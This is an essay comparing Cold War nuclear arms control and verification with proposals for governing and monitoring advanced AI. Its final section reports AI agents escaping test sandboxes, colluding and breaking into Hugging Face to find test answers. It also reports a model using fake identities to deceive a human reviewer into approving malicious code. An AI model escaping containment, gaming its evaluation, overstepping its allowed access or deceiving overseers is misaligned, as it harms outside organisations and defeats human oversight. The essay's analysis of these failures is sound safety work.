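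A full test ban had to cover underground tests, which seismologists could not always tell from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept and how much spying it feared, not seismology. The treaty that followed in August 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where outsiders could detect them from a distance, but still allowed underground tests. It ended most of the fallout, but the two countries carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

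### Ships, screens and the scare of 1983

American and Soviet warships shadowed and harassed each other throughout the 1960s. On 10 and 11 May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with two Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union agreed to them in November 1970, shortly after one of its destroyers hit a British aircraft carrier. The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, to signal their intentions, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships.

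Officers from the two navies also agreed to meet every year to review incidents. They kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Collisions did not stop altogether. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over the right of passage that the agreement did not settle.

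NORAD's staff could act faster because they needed nobody else's consent. After the false alarm of November 1979, they moved software testing off the live warning system. After a faulty chip caused another in June 1980, engineers added checks to catch corrupted messages. The first repair did not prevent the second alarm because that alarm came from a different part of the system. Neither repair gave Moscow a way to know that an American alert was a mistake. That came only with two later agreements. A 1987 agreement set up "nuclear risk reduction centers" in both capitals to exchange notices, and a 1988 agreement required each side to announce launches of long-range missiles at least a day ahead.

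The link between the 1983 scare and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is much looser. Reagan wrote in his diary that November that the Soviet leaders seemed so afraid of an attack that someone ought to reassure them, and in January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech. But some of his advisers had wanted a softer approach before the scare. Any lesson also seems to have taken effect slowly, since Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks in November 1983, when new American missiles reached Europe, and did not return for more than a year.

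Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and his change of policy explains the treaty better than anything that happened in 1983. In February 1987 he dropped his demand that any deal on these missiles also limit American missile defences. He and Reagan signed the treaty that December, and by 1991 their governments had destroyed 2,692 missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. At most, we can safely say that the scare made Reagan more willing to respond when a Soviet leader wanted to talk.

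### How rivals checked each other

The Baruch Plan had failed partly because checking compliance required entering Soviet territory. From the early 1960s, satellites made some checking possible from orbit. Analysts could use satellite photographs to count missile silos, bombers and submarines under construction. In the first agreements to limit long-range weapons, in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them.

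But a satellite cannot see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so negotiators agreed on counting rules. If a country had tested a type of missile with ten warheads, every missile of that type counted as ten, whatever it actually carried. The count could be far off for a particular missile, but neither side had to open one to apply the rule.

For the INF Treaty the two governments had to go further, because missiles on trucks are easy to hide. American negotiators proposed inspections anywhere and at short notice. Soviet officials had refused such access for forty years. When they began to accept it, American intelligence agencies and arms manufacturers realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to their own sites, and Washington narrowed its proposal to an agreed list of places. Banning the missiles completely made verification easier, because even one missile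 would be a violation. For thirteen years American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors lived outside one in Utah.

The two sides accepted inspection once it applied to both of them, took place at sites each had declared, and followed rules about what inspectors could see. It also required a Soviet leader who thought secrecy was doing his country more harm than good. Stalin had opposed foreign inspectors, and probably no set of rules would have changed his mind.

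START I, which the two presidents signed in 1991, combined satellites, counting rules, data exchanges and visits. New START, which replaced it in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each side gave its missiles and bombers identifying numbers and told the other when it moved them. NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026) reports that the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 such notices. Each could also make up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

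Up to ten of these visits were to bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads under a cover that hid their design. If a country had overloaded one missile in ten, inspectors making ten random picks a year would have had about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one in the first year, and an 88% chance over two years. If it had overloaded only one in a hundred, the chance would have been about 10% a year, but cheating on that scale would not have changed the balance of forces. Verification could therefore be useful without being certain to catch every violation, provided that both governments agreed on how much undetected cheating they could tolerate.

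### Lessons that were lost or refused

The list of scares and reforms makes learning look more regular than it was, because it includes only scares that led to reforms. Washington could learn nothing from the danger aboard the submarine B-59 in 1962 until the story came out in 2002. After the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, American and Russian leaders agreed to build a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share warning data. They signed the final terms in June 2000, but the centre never opened.

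The strategist Colin Gray opposed arms control, arguing that rivals can reach agreements only when relations are good enough that they hardly need them, and that the agreements fail when relations turn bad. The INF Treaty fits his argument well, since it followed Gorbachev's new policy, but the naval agreement is a poor fit because it was useful when relations were bad.

Several of the larger treaties have collapsed, as Gray would have expected. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles, so that neither side would fear losing its ability to retaliate. The United States left it in June 2002 to build defences against countries such as North Korea. The next day Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In 2019 the United States left the INF Treaty after years of accusing Russia of deploying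 a missile that broke it, which Russia denied. In November 2024 Russia attacked Ukraine with a missile of a range the treaty had banned.

New START's inspections ended well before its limits did. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that the inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023 over American support for Ukraine, but promised to respect its caps. For its last three years, the treaty therefore depended mostly on that promise and on each side's own intelligence.

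New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, but Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official in charge of arms control, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate" because it left out China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). That is a real gap in the treaty, but it does not explain why it was better to have no limits on Russia while looking for a way to include China, which has far fewer warheads and does not want to take part.

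### What still limits American and Russian forces

For the first time in more than fifty years, no treaty caps the number of long-range nuclear weapons that the United States or Russia may deploy. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. When the six months were up, Kommersant cited a source who said there was no dialogue on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, roughly "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026).

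On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, saw no reason to expect negotiations soon, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that anyone can adapt the Cold War model to three large nuclear powers with unresolved disputes in several regions.

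The rules that remain are mostly about behaviour. The United States and Russia still have the hotline, the Incidents at Sea agreement and the ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) notes that they also still give notice of missile launches and run the risk reduction centres. On 11 September 2001 American officials used the centres to assure Moscow that their heightened alert was not aimed at Russia. China has a launch-notice agreement with Russia but none with the United States, though it voluntarily gave warning of its missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

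Agreements to warn a rival about missile tests have tended to survive better than caps on weapons. A government gives up little by sharing this information, and leaving the rival uninformed would be dangerous for both countries. But a government may come to see a cap as a danger in itself if it thinks it is falling behind or that a third country is catching up.

### What made a near miss teach

Safeguards improved fastest when the people who saw a fault had a record of it and worked for someone who could order a repair. NORAD's engineers could reproduce and trace the June 1980 error, and the Air Force had the wreckage from Goldsboro. But NORAD had kept no log of its earlier false messages, so nobody could have noticed a pattern in them. Soviet officers also had little reason to report a fault if they expected to be punished for it.

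The authority also had to be willing to accept the drawbacks of the change. Kennedy could force locks on the weapons in Europe because he cared more about custody than about a few seconds' delay. The military's preference for readiness prevailed longer for missiles in America, and it kept unsafe bomber weapons in service for thirteen years after a safer design existed. Engineers inside the system had long understood the problem with the bomber weapons, but it took outsiders to get anything done.

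Nobody could give orders to both rivals, so a near miss led to an agreement only if both sides would lose from the next one. Neither navy, for example, gained anything from a collision. Even then, cooperation was not always possible, because sharing safety equipment can reveal secrets. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that rivals can share a simple idea fairly easily, but that helping with complex equipment requires close technical contact, and so a good deal of trust. In 1962 a Pentagon official could explain the purpose of coded locks in a public speech, partly so that the Soviets would hear it, but helping a rival build them into its own warheads would have meant learning how those warheads worked.

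People also needed time between crises to put safeguards in place. The Cuban crisis lasted thirteen days, and the hotline came into service ten months later. The naval agreement took five years, during which the ships kept harassing each other. These delays were tolerable because the next crisis did not come soon and the collisions were small. If a second confrontation like Cuba had begun in the spring of 1963, Kennedy and Khrushchev would have had to manage it with the same telegrams and bicycle messenger.

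## Few actors and visible arsenals: whether AI has them

Neither the small number of nuclear states nor rivals' ability to count each other's arsenals was inevitable. In 1963 the American government expected far more nuclear states than exist today, and until the 1960s it could not count Soviet missiles. According to the alarming argument, nuclear management relied on these conditions, among others, and AI lacks them. Even if AI lacks them now, people might be able to create them for AI if they created them for nuclear weapons.

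### Why there are nine nuclear states

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads Longview Philanthropy's nuclear weapons programme, traces this forecast in Asterisk magazine to a secret study by Robert McNamara. McNamara named eight countries that might build the bomb by 1973: China, India, Israel, South Africa, Australia, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. The first four eventually built it, though only China and Israel did so by 1973, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads. McNamara's bigger mistake was to expect many more countries to follow as the cost fell.

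Forecasters at the time tended to assume that any state able to build the bomb would do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation. Today about two dozen countries have some of the capacity needed to build nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

The difficulty of making bomb fuel helped limit the number of nuclear states. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly what a first bomb requires. Making that much takes specialised plants that spies and satellites can look for. This slowed every programme, but it doesn't explain why Japan, which has plants that could make bomb fuel, has never built a bomb.

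Outside pressure and domestic politics explain more of these cases. Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche, nuclear policy specialists at the Carnegie Endowment, reviewed them in a September 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval published in Russian translation. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, including promises of protection and threats to end military support. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. Argentina and Brazil stopped after they returned to democracy. Panda and LaRoche also credit Israeli air strikes with destroying the programmes of Iraq and Syria. They overstate the effect in Iraq, where Israel bombed a reactor in 1981 but inspectors still found a secret weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War.

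The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 turned separate decisions like these into a general bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the states that already had the weapons to work towards disarmament. The treaty was weak at first, and France and China stayed outside it until 1992. Exporting countries tightened their rules only after India tested a device in 1974. Inspectors gained wider powers only after they missed Iraq's programme, and those powers apply in just the 140 or so states that have accepted them.

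Robichaud concludes that most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages of the bomb and decided against it. This explains the evidence better than any single barrier, such as scarce fuel, alliances or the treaty, because none of them stopped India, Israel, Pakistan or North Korea, which wanted the weapons badly enough to overcome them. The barriers mainly influenced undecided governments, by making the bomb harder to get and less useful.

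| What held the number down | Where it mattered | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce bomb fuel | Every programme, by adding cost and years | Partial: a few firms make the most advanced chips |
| Protection and pressure from a superpower | South Korea, Taiwan | Weak: the developers are mostly companies |
| High cost for a doubtful benefit | Sweden, Switzerland | Mostly absent: AI has many profitable uses |
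| Political change at home | Argentina, Brazil, South Africa | Possible, but there is no example yet |

The NPT remains in force and almost every state belongs to it, but its review conferences in 2015, 2022 and 2026 all failed to agree on a final document. The case for copying the treaty is weaker when its own members can't agree on how well it is working.

It is harder to say whether the peace depended on there being so few nuclear states. Nine states form 36 pairs that could in principle fight each other, and 25 states would form 300. Most of those pairs would have no quarrel, so the danger would not have risen in proportion. But each new nuclear state would have added a warning system and officers who might misread it. Waltz argued instead that a slow spread of nuclear weapons would make war less likely. Most of the known near misses involved only the United States and the Soviet Union,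 so having few nuclear states was not enough to make the world safe.

### How many developers AI has

The number of leading AI developers is similarly small as of October 2026. Five American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build most of the strongest systems, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not far behind. Two governments therefore have jurisdiction over nearly all frontier AI development. A January 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs estimated that American companies had roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10 percent.

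A deal between two governments should be easier to reach than one among nine. Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) argues that the United States and China, though neither has a monopoly, together have enough computing power to decide what controls advanced AI should have. But the two governments do not own AI as they own their warheads. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments built two. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, concludes that Washington cannot manage AI through the central secrecy or direct state control it used for the bomb.

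The leading companies are also only some of the actors that matter. A 1945-type bomb would still be a terrible weapon today, and only ten states have built any nuclear weapon in 81 years. AI abilities spread much faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had counted more than 30 models trained at about the scale of GPT-4 by June 2025, little more than two years after OpenAI released GPT-4.

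Many of these models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. In October 2025 Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models overall. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. These averages cover different sets of models, and the gaps may have changed since, but both are much shorter than the four years of the American nuclear monopoly. If a company withheld its newest model after finding a dangerous ability in it, someone else might publish a model with the same ability within a year.

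How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Michael Horowitz, who directs Perry World House, and Lauren Kahn, of Georgetown University, argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that the comparison should be dropped, because even the oldest nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while the value of an AI model depends on how well it performs. They are right about competition between states, because an army with last year's model may be at a disadvantage against one with this year's. But an old model can be just as dangerous if someone misuses it. A model that could help someone make a pathogen could still do so after a better one came out, and the pathogen would be as much of a threat unless defences against it had improved.

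### Copying a model and copying a bomb design

Secrecy about bomb design did less to keep the number of nuclear states low than people often suppose. Between 1964 and 1967, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California had three young physicists with no weapons experience design a bomb from public information, and their design was credible. Panda wrote in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists that the Manhattan Project's scientists already knew that no essential secret could keep other states from the bomb. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to make the uranium or plutonium, build the weapon and find a way to deliver it.

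Someone who copies a model's weights gets the finished model without having to train it, the most expensive part of the work. A model with a trillion weights stored in one byte each takes up one terabyte, which would take a little over two hours to copy over a connection that carries a billion bits per second. A single server with eight recent high-end chips could hold the model in memory. Such a server costs a few hundred thousand dollars, which many companies and criminal groups can afford.

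Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but this offers little protection once other people have the model weights. Klyman and Piliero note that anyone can cheaply remove these guardrails by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on new examples). The developer also cannot recall the copies. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes two specialists who say that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to publicly releasing a generally usable and improvable capability.

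Chips still limit what a thief can do with a copied model. A company with 100,000 chips can run the model for millions of people or use thousands of copies for research, while a group with eight chips can run it only on a small scale. That difference should matter for harms that need scale, such as cyberattacks against many targets, but less for harms that need only a few good answers. Scarce chips therefore still provide some of the protection that scarce uranium provided against the bomb, but much less once the weights are public.

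### Arsenals that rivals could not see

Before it had satellites, the United States had trouble telling even whether the Soviet Union had a bomb. According to Robichaud, American intelligence judged in 1949 that the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953 and the earliest possible date was 1950. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. American aircraft picked up radioactive particles from the test, but Panda notes that analysts still disagreed about whether they came from a weapon or an accident.

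In the late 1950s many American politicians and officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960, and the United States was already expanding its own forces because of such fears. The first successful American photographic satellite flew in August 1960, and within about a year satellite pictures had ended the scare. Satellites still missed the tactical warheads in Cuba, so part of the Soviet arsenal was hidden during the most dangerous crisis of the nuclear age.

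Rivals avoided nuclear war for the first fifteen years without visible arsenals. Over the next three decades, satellites, counting rules and inspections made those arsenals partly visible. Visibility probably helped most by limiting worst-case planning. A government that can't see a rival's forces tends to prepare for the largest force the rival might have, and the rival may then see those preparations as a threat. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) expect the same problem with AI, because governments already fear that a rival will be the first to cross some decisive threshold.

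### What a rival can observe about AI

Large training runs need a lot of equipment in a few places. A developer who wanted to train a model with 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, on chips that each do 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would need about 129,000 chips. With cooling and other equipment, each chip might use 1.4 kilowatts, for a total of about 180 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 150,000 American homes. The buildings, transformers and power lines for this are hard to hide from a satellite. A developer who spread the work over ten sites would need only 18 megawatts at each, and those sites would be harder to tell apart from ordinary data centres.

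| What a rival wants to know | What it can see from outside | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips the country has | Sales and factory output, since few firms make them | Smuggled or resold chips |
| Where the chips are | Large buildings, cooling, power supply | Small or scattered clusters |
| What the chips are doing | Roughly how much power a site uses | Whether they are training a model or serving customers |
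| How efficient the developer's methods are | Published research | Unpublished algorithms |
| What the resulting model can do | Released models, which anyone can test | Models that the developer keeps to itself |

Released models are easier to inspect than warheads were. An American official can open an account with a Chinese AI service, or download an open-weight model, and test it the same afternoon. Soviet officers had no such access to American missiles. But the models that would worry a rival most are those a developer uses internally before release or never releases. A nuclear test shakes the ground and leaves particles in the air, while Panda warns that an AI breakthrough may give no such signal when it first happens.

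A bomb also needs about the same amount of plutonium in 2026 as it did in 1945, whereas the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models has been falling. Epoch estimated in 2024 that it was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer would need only about a twentieth as much three years later. An agreement with a fixed limit on computing power would gradually miss more of the models it was meant to cover, and the two sides would have to renegotiate the limit every year or two.

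Inspectors could settle some disputes about missiles by measurement. Under the INF Treaty, they had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They did so by measuring neutrons from the warheads, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Any trained expert could repeat such a measurement. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent that detects whether an AI system will cause harm, and doubt that researchers can yet interpret a neural network's internal workings well enough to convince every other expert.

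### How inspectors might check an AI agreement

Most current proposals would monitor chips and how people use them, because inspectors cannot measure danger in the model itself. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) set out much of this approach. He compared three kinds of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with enough preparation, checking large-scale AI development would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already managed. He called for substantial preparation. Engineers would have to develop ways to check chips without exposing company secrets, and governments would have to set up a partial inspection system that they could expand quickly when the politics allowed.

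In the same year, Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* described how the checking might work. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a record of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep enough information about each training run to show how those weights were produced. Inspectors would examine records from a random selection of chips and ask the developer to account for them. They would also track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

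Random checks work well on the chips that inspectors know about. If a country declares 100,000 chips and uses 5 percent of them for a forbidden training run, inspectors who check 60 chips at random have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one that was used for it. If the country keeps those 5,000 chips off its list, no sampling from the list will find them. This is why the history of chip smuggling matters so much to these proposals. Baker and colleagues suggested in 2025 that several independent methods, including monitoring devices attached to the chips and protection for employees who report violations, could make up for each other's gaps. Engineers have yet to build or test many of these technologies.

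Daley describes a possible agreement of this kind between the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing power. National laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters to keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint office would compare a narrow set of these records with lists of chips, and could ask for access to a site if it found a discrepancy. The agreement would only give each side warning, not cap what either could build, so it would require less of them than New START did.

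Citing research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is so rare, Daley warns that even this would be difficult, because the access that reassures a rival also reveals weaknesses the rival could exploit. Records that reveal fewer secrets leave more doubt about compliance. As AI gets better at analysing the records, it will find more violations but also infer more of what the other side wanted to keep private. Domestic opponents can use whatever doubt remains to demand more intrusive checks.

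His example also depends on both countries expecting a close race. If one thought a short lead would become a permanent monopoly, it would have good reason to conceal its training runs, and the agreement would give it little in return. The Baruch Plan faced the same problem, and better monitoring equipment would not have made it succeed.

Panda and McKeon add that AI researchers often confuse two kinds of nuclear inspection. The IAEA checks that a country does not divert its civilian nuclear material to weapons. Arms control treaties let rival governments check each other, under rules that each has negotiated for its own protection. A proposal to monitor companies' use of chips within a country resembles the IAEA's work, while Daley's agreement is closer to an arms control treaty such as New START. They argue that the main obstacles to nuclear inspection were political and that the same will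 probably be true for AI. They advise preparing the technical methods now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, so that the methods are ready if the politics change.

### Whether chips are the new uranium

Horowitz and Kahn think the non-proliferation approach is a mistake for AI. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get, as they did with uranium and plutonium. The best AI chips come mainly from one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, which depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, but Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually. They also cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced chips to China despite American export controls. If slightly older open models are good enough for most business, military and criminal purposes, they argue, controlling the newest chips would leave most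 of the important uses uncontrolled. They would rather work through bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for widely available technology.

Robichaud comes closest to the opposing view. He accepts that the comparison often breaks down, but expects computing power to be the limiting input for AI, as highly enriched uranium and plutonium were for the bomb. He notes that outsiders can find and observe the large clusters needed for training. He is also encouraged by how long the nuclear rules took to work. They were weak in 1970, and governments spent decades strengthening them after shocks such as India's nuclear test.

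The objection from Horowitz and Kahn is convincing against any plan to stop AI from spreading. It is weaker against a plan to monitor the largest training runs, which need bulky equipment from a few suppliers. Horowitz and Kahn themselves accept that export controls can delay competitors for a while. Tracking chips could therefore help governments see who is preparing to build the next frontier model, but it would give them almost no information about who already has a copy of the last one. The decades that Robichaud describes are also a poor precedent if a new ability reaches the public within months.

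Panda and LaRoche make a broader objection in the *Foreign Affairs* essay. They argue that people who want to copy the nuclear rules credit those rules with successes that are still in dispute, since much of the restraint came from superpower pressure and war was only narrowly avoided several times. They discuss a proposal by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, to allow powerful AI chips only in countries with strong enough domestic regulation. This would copy the NPT's division between states that may have the dangerous technology and states that may not. The NPT could offer the second group reactors in exchange for giving up bombs. An AI version would need a similar offer, and it is hard to see what that would be, because the same chips and models serve peaceful and harmful purposes. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps chemists find new drugs and could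 also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

That leaves agreements about behaviour, which also lasted longest between the United States and Russia. Klyman and Piliero suggest that governments notify each other of dangerous AI incidents and of the start of large training runs, much as the Incidents at Sea agreement required navies to signal their manoeuvres. The specialists who met at the Federation of American Scientists also preferred small steps to a single large institution. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent than any international framework. Daley's example supports this, because its records would come from private laboratories and cloud providers. Neither government could share those records with the other until its own laws required companies to keep them.

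## Weapons kept unused and AI systems in daily use

Governments could use records from laboratories and cloud providers to find out who is building advanced AI, but not whether the resulting systems stay under control. Controlling warheads mostly means making sure that nothing happens, whereas AI developers want their systems to act all day for millions of people and want to prevent only a small part of what those systems could do.

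### Surety

The US Department of Defense uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control, so that none gets into the wrong hands or is launched inadvertently. In War on the Rocks in September 2026, the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons argued that surety is much harder to achieve for AI. Soldiers guard warheads, and governments build systems to prevent unauthorised use. But AI companies depend on spreading their products quickly and widely, and they do not strictly guard their models against people with bad intentions.

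She grants that companies have taken modest precautions. Anthropic at first shared its model Claude Mythos 5 with a limited group, so that trusted organisations could repair weaknesses in their software, and OpenAI delayed the release of its most advanced model. She concludes that if these models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they should have the same surety as warheads, but she doubts that this is possible.

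Heavy use is a large part of the difficulty with AI. Suppose that a model completes 100 million tasks a day and does something dangerous in one of every billion. That rate is a thousand times lower than the Pentagon's one-in-a-million limit on the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident, but the model would still do something dangerous about every ten days, while few warheads are ever in an accident. Heavy use also makes safeguards more of a burden. A lock on a warhead gets in the way only when someone needs to arm it, but a safeguard that slows an AI system or makes it refuse requests inconveniences customers every day.

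Gibbons also asks who controls nuclear weapons and AI. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, but voters elect the president, Congress can impeach, and officers can refuse an illegal order. The head of an AI company who decides to release a model answers to investors.

Her comparison is too strict for most of what AI does, since nearly all of it is harmless, unlike a nuclear detonation. A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can also monitor how people use it and cut off their access. The argument applies best to models whose weights anyone can download, and to experimental models that companies test with reduced safeguards.

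### Agents that take steps of their own

A stored warhead does nothing until a person acts or an accident damages it, whereas an AI agent is a model that works out its own steps towards a goal and can use software to carry them out.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them with reduced safeguards in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from outside systems. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and were active inside its systems for about two and a half days. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

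Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents were trying to manipulate the test's scoring. METR estimated that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody had told them to attack a company. Fortune (2026) reported that a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

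A barrier against agents like these has to withstand a search for its weak points, whereas a fire or impact can hit the weak point of a bomb's lock only by chance. Suppose, as an invented example, that a sandbox has one flaw and that any single attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding it. One agent making ten attempts would almost certainly fail, but if 1,200 agents make ten attempts each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. A flaw that would hardly matter in an accident can therefore matter a great deal when many agents are searching for it. The closest nuclear problem is theft, where guards also face an opponent who will try another way in if the first fails.

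People still made the decisions that let the agents out. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects talk of "rogue" AI. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Both claims could be true. If the state is right, ordinary care would have prevented the attack, which is reassuring about the technology but not about the people managing it.

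### What followed the July attack

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In August OpenAI published a technical report. Its main admission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), was that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised better isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. It also halted training of its latest models for two weeks.

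On 20 September, after OpenAI had made some of these changes, an agent got out of its sandbox during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours because nothing stopped it automatically. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of its own agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

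The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

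Reuters wrote in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given.

California's lawsuit is at an early stage, and no court has tested its claims. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK notes that the figure of 80 does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. The incidents in the complaint involve the Wikimedia Foundation, Australian government websites, a shared code library and OpenAI's own research systems.

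Other companies have had similar failures, though less is public about them. Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked three outside organisations, according to *Can Trump and Xi cooperate to guide humanity through the AI revolution?* by Alan Finkel, Australia's former chief scientist. Meta has also said its AI systems hacked into places they should not have been. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* includes Google among the companies that have reported hacking incidents, but gives no details.

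Garton Ash (2026) reports in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* that while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos online, the model tried to insert malicious code into a shared software project. It created fake identities to press a human reviewer into approving the code. Nuclear safeguards rely heavily on a second person's consent, and in this test the model tried to obtain such consent by deception.

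### Near misses or ordinary accidents

The July attack passes the barrier test as a near miss for a very damaging cyberattack, because it is easy to describe how one could have led to the other. The agents gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and could have changed its private source code, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Altered software could then have spread unnoticed to many of the more than 18 million developers, researchers and creators who use the platform.

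The sandbox, the separation between agents, OpenAI's monitoring and some of Hugging Face's own defences all failed along that path. Hugging Face did detect the agents' activity, although it took days. Its investigators rebuilt a timeline of about 17,600 actions and found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected with tests of this kind.

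The narrow goal also limited the damage, though nobody had designed it as a safeguard. Agents with the same access but a different task could have done much more harm, so by the standard for nuclear luck, that part of the escape was luck. Gibbons makes a related point when she asks what would happen if someone gave such agents a malicious task.

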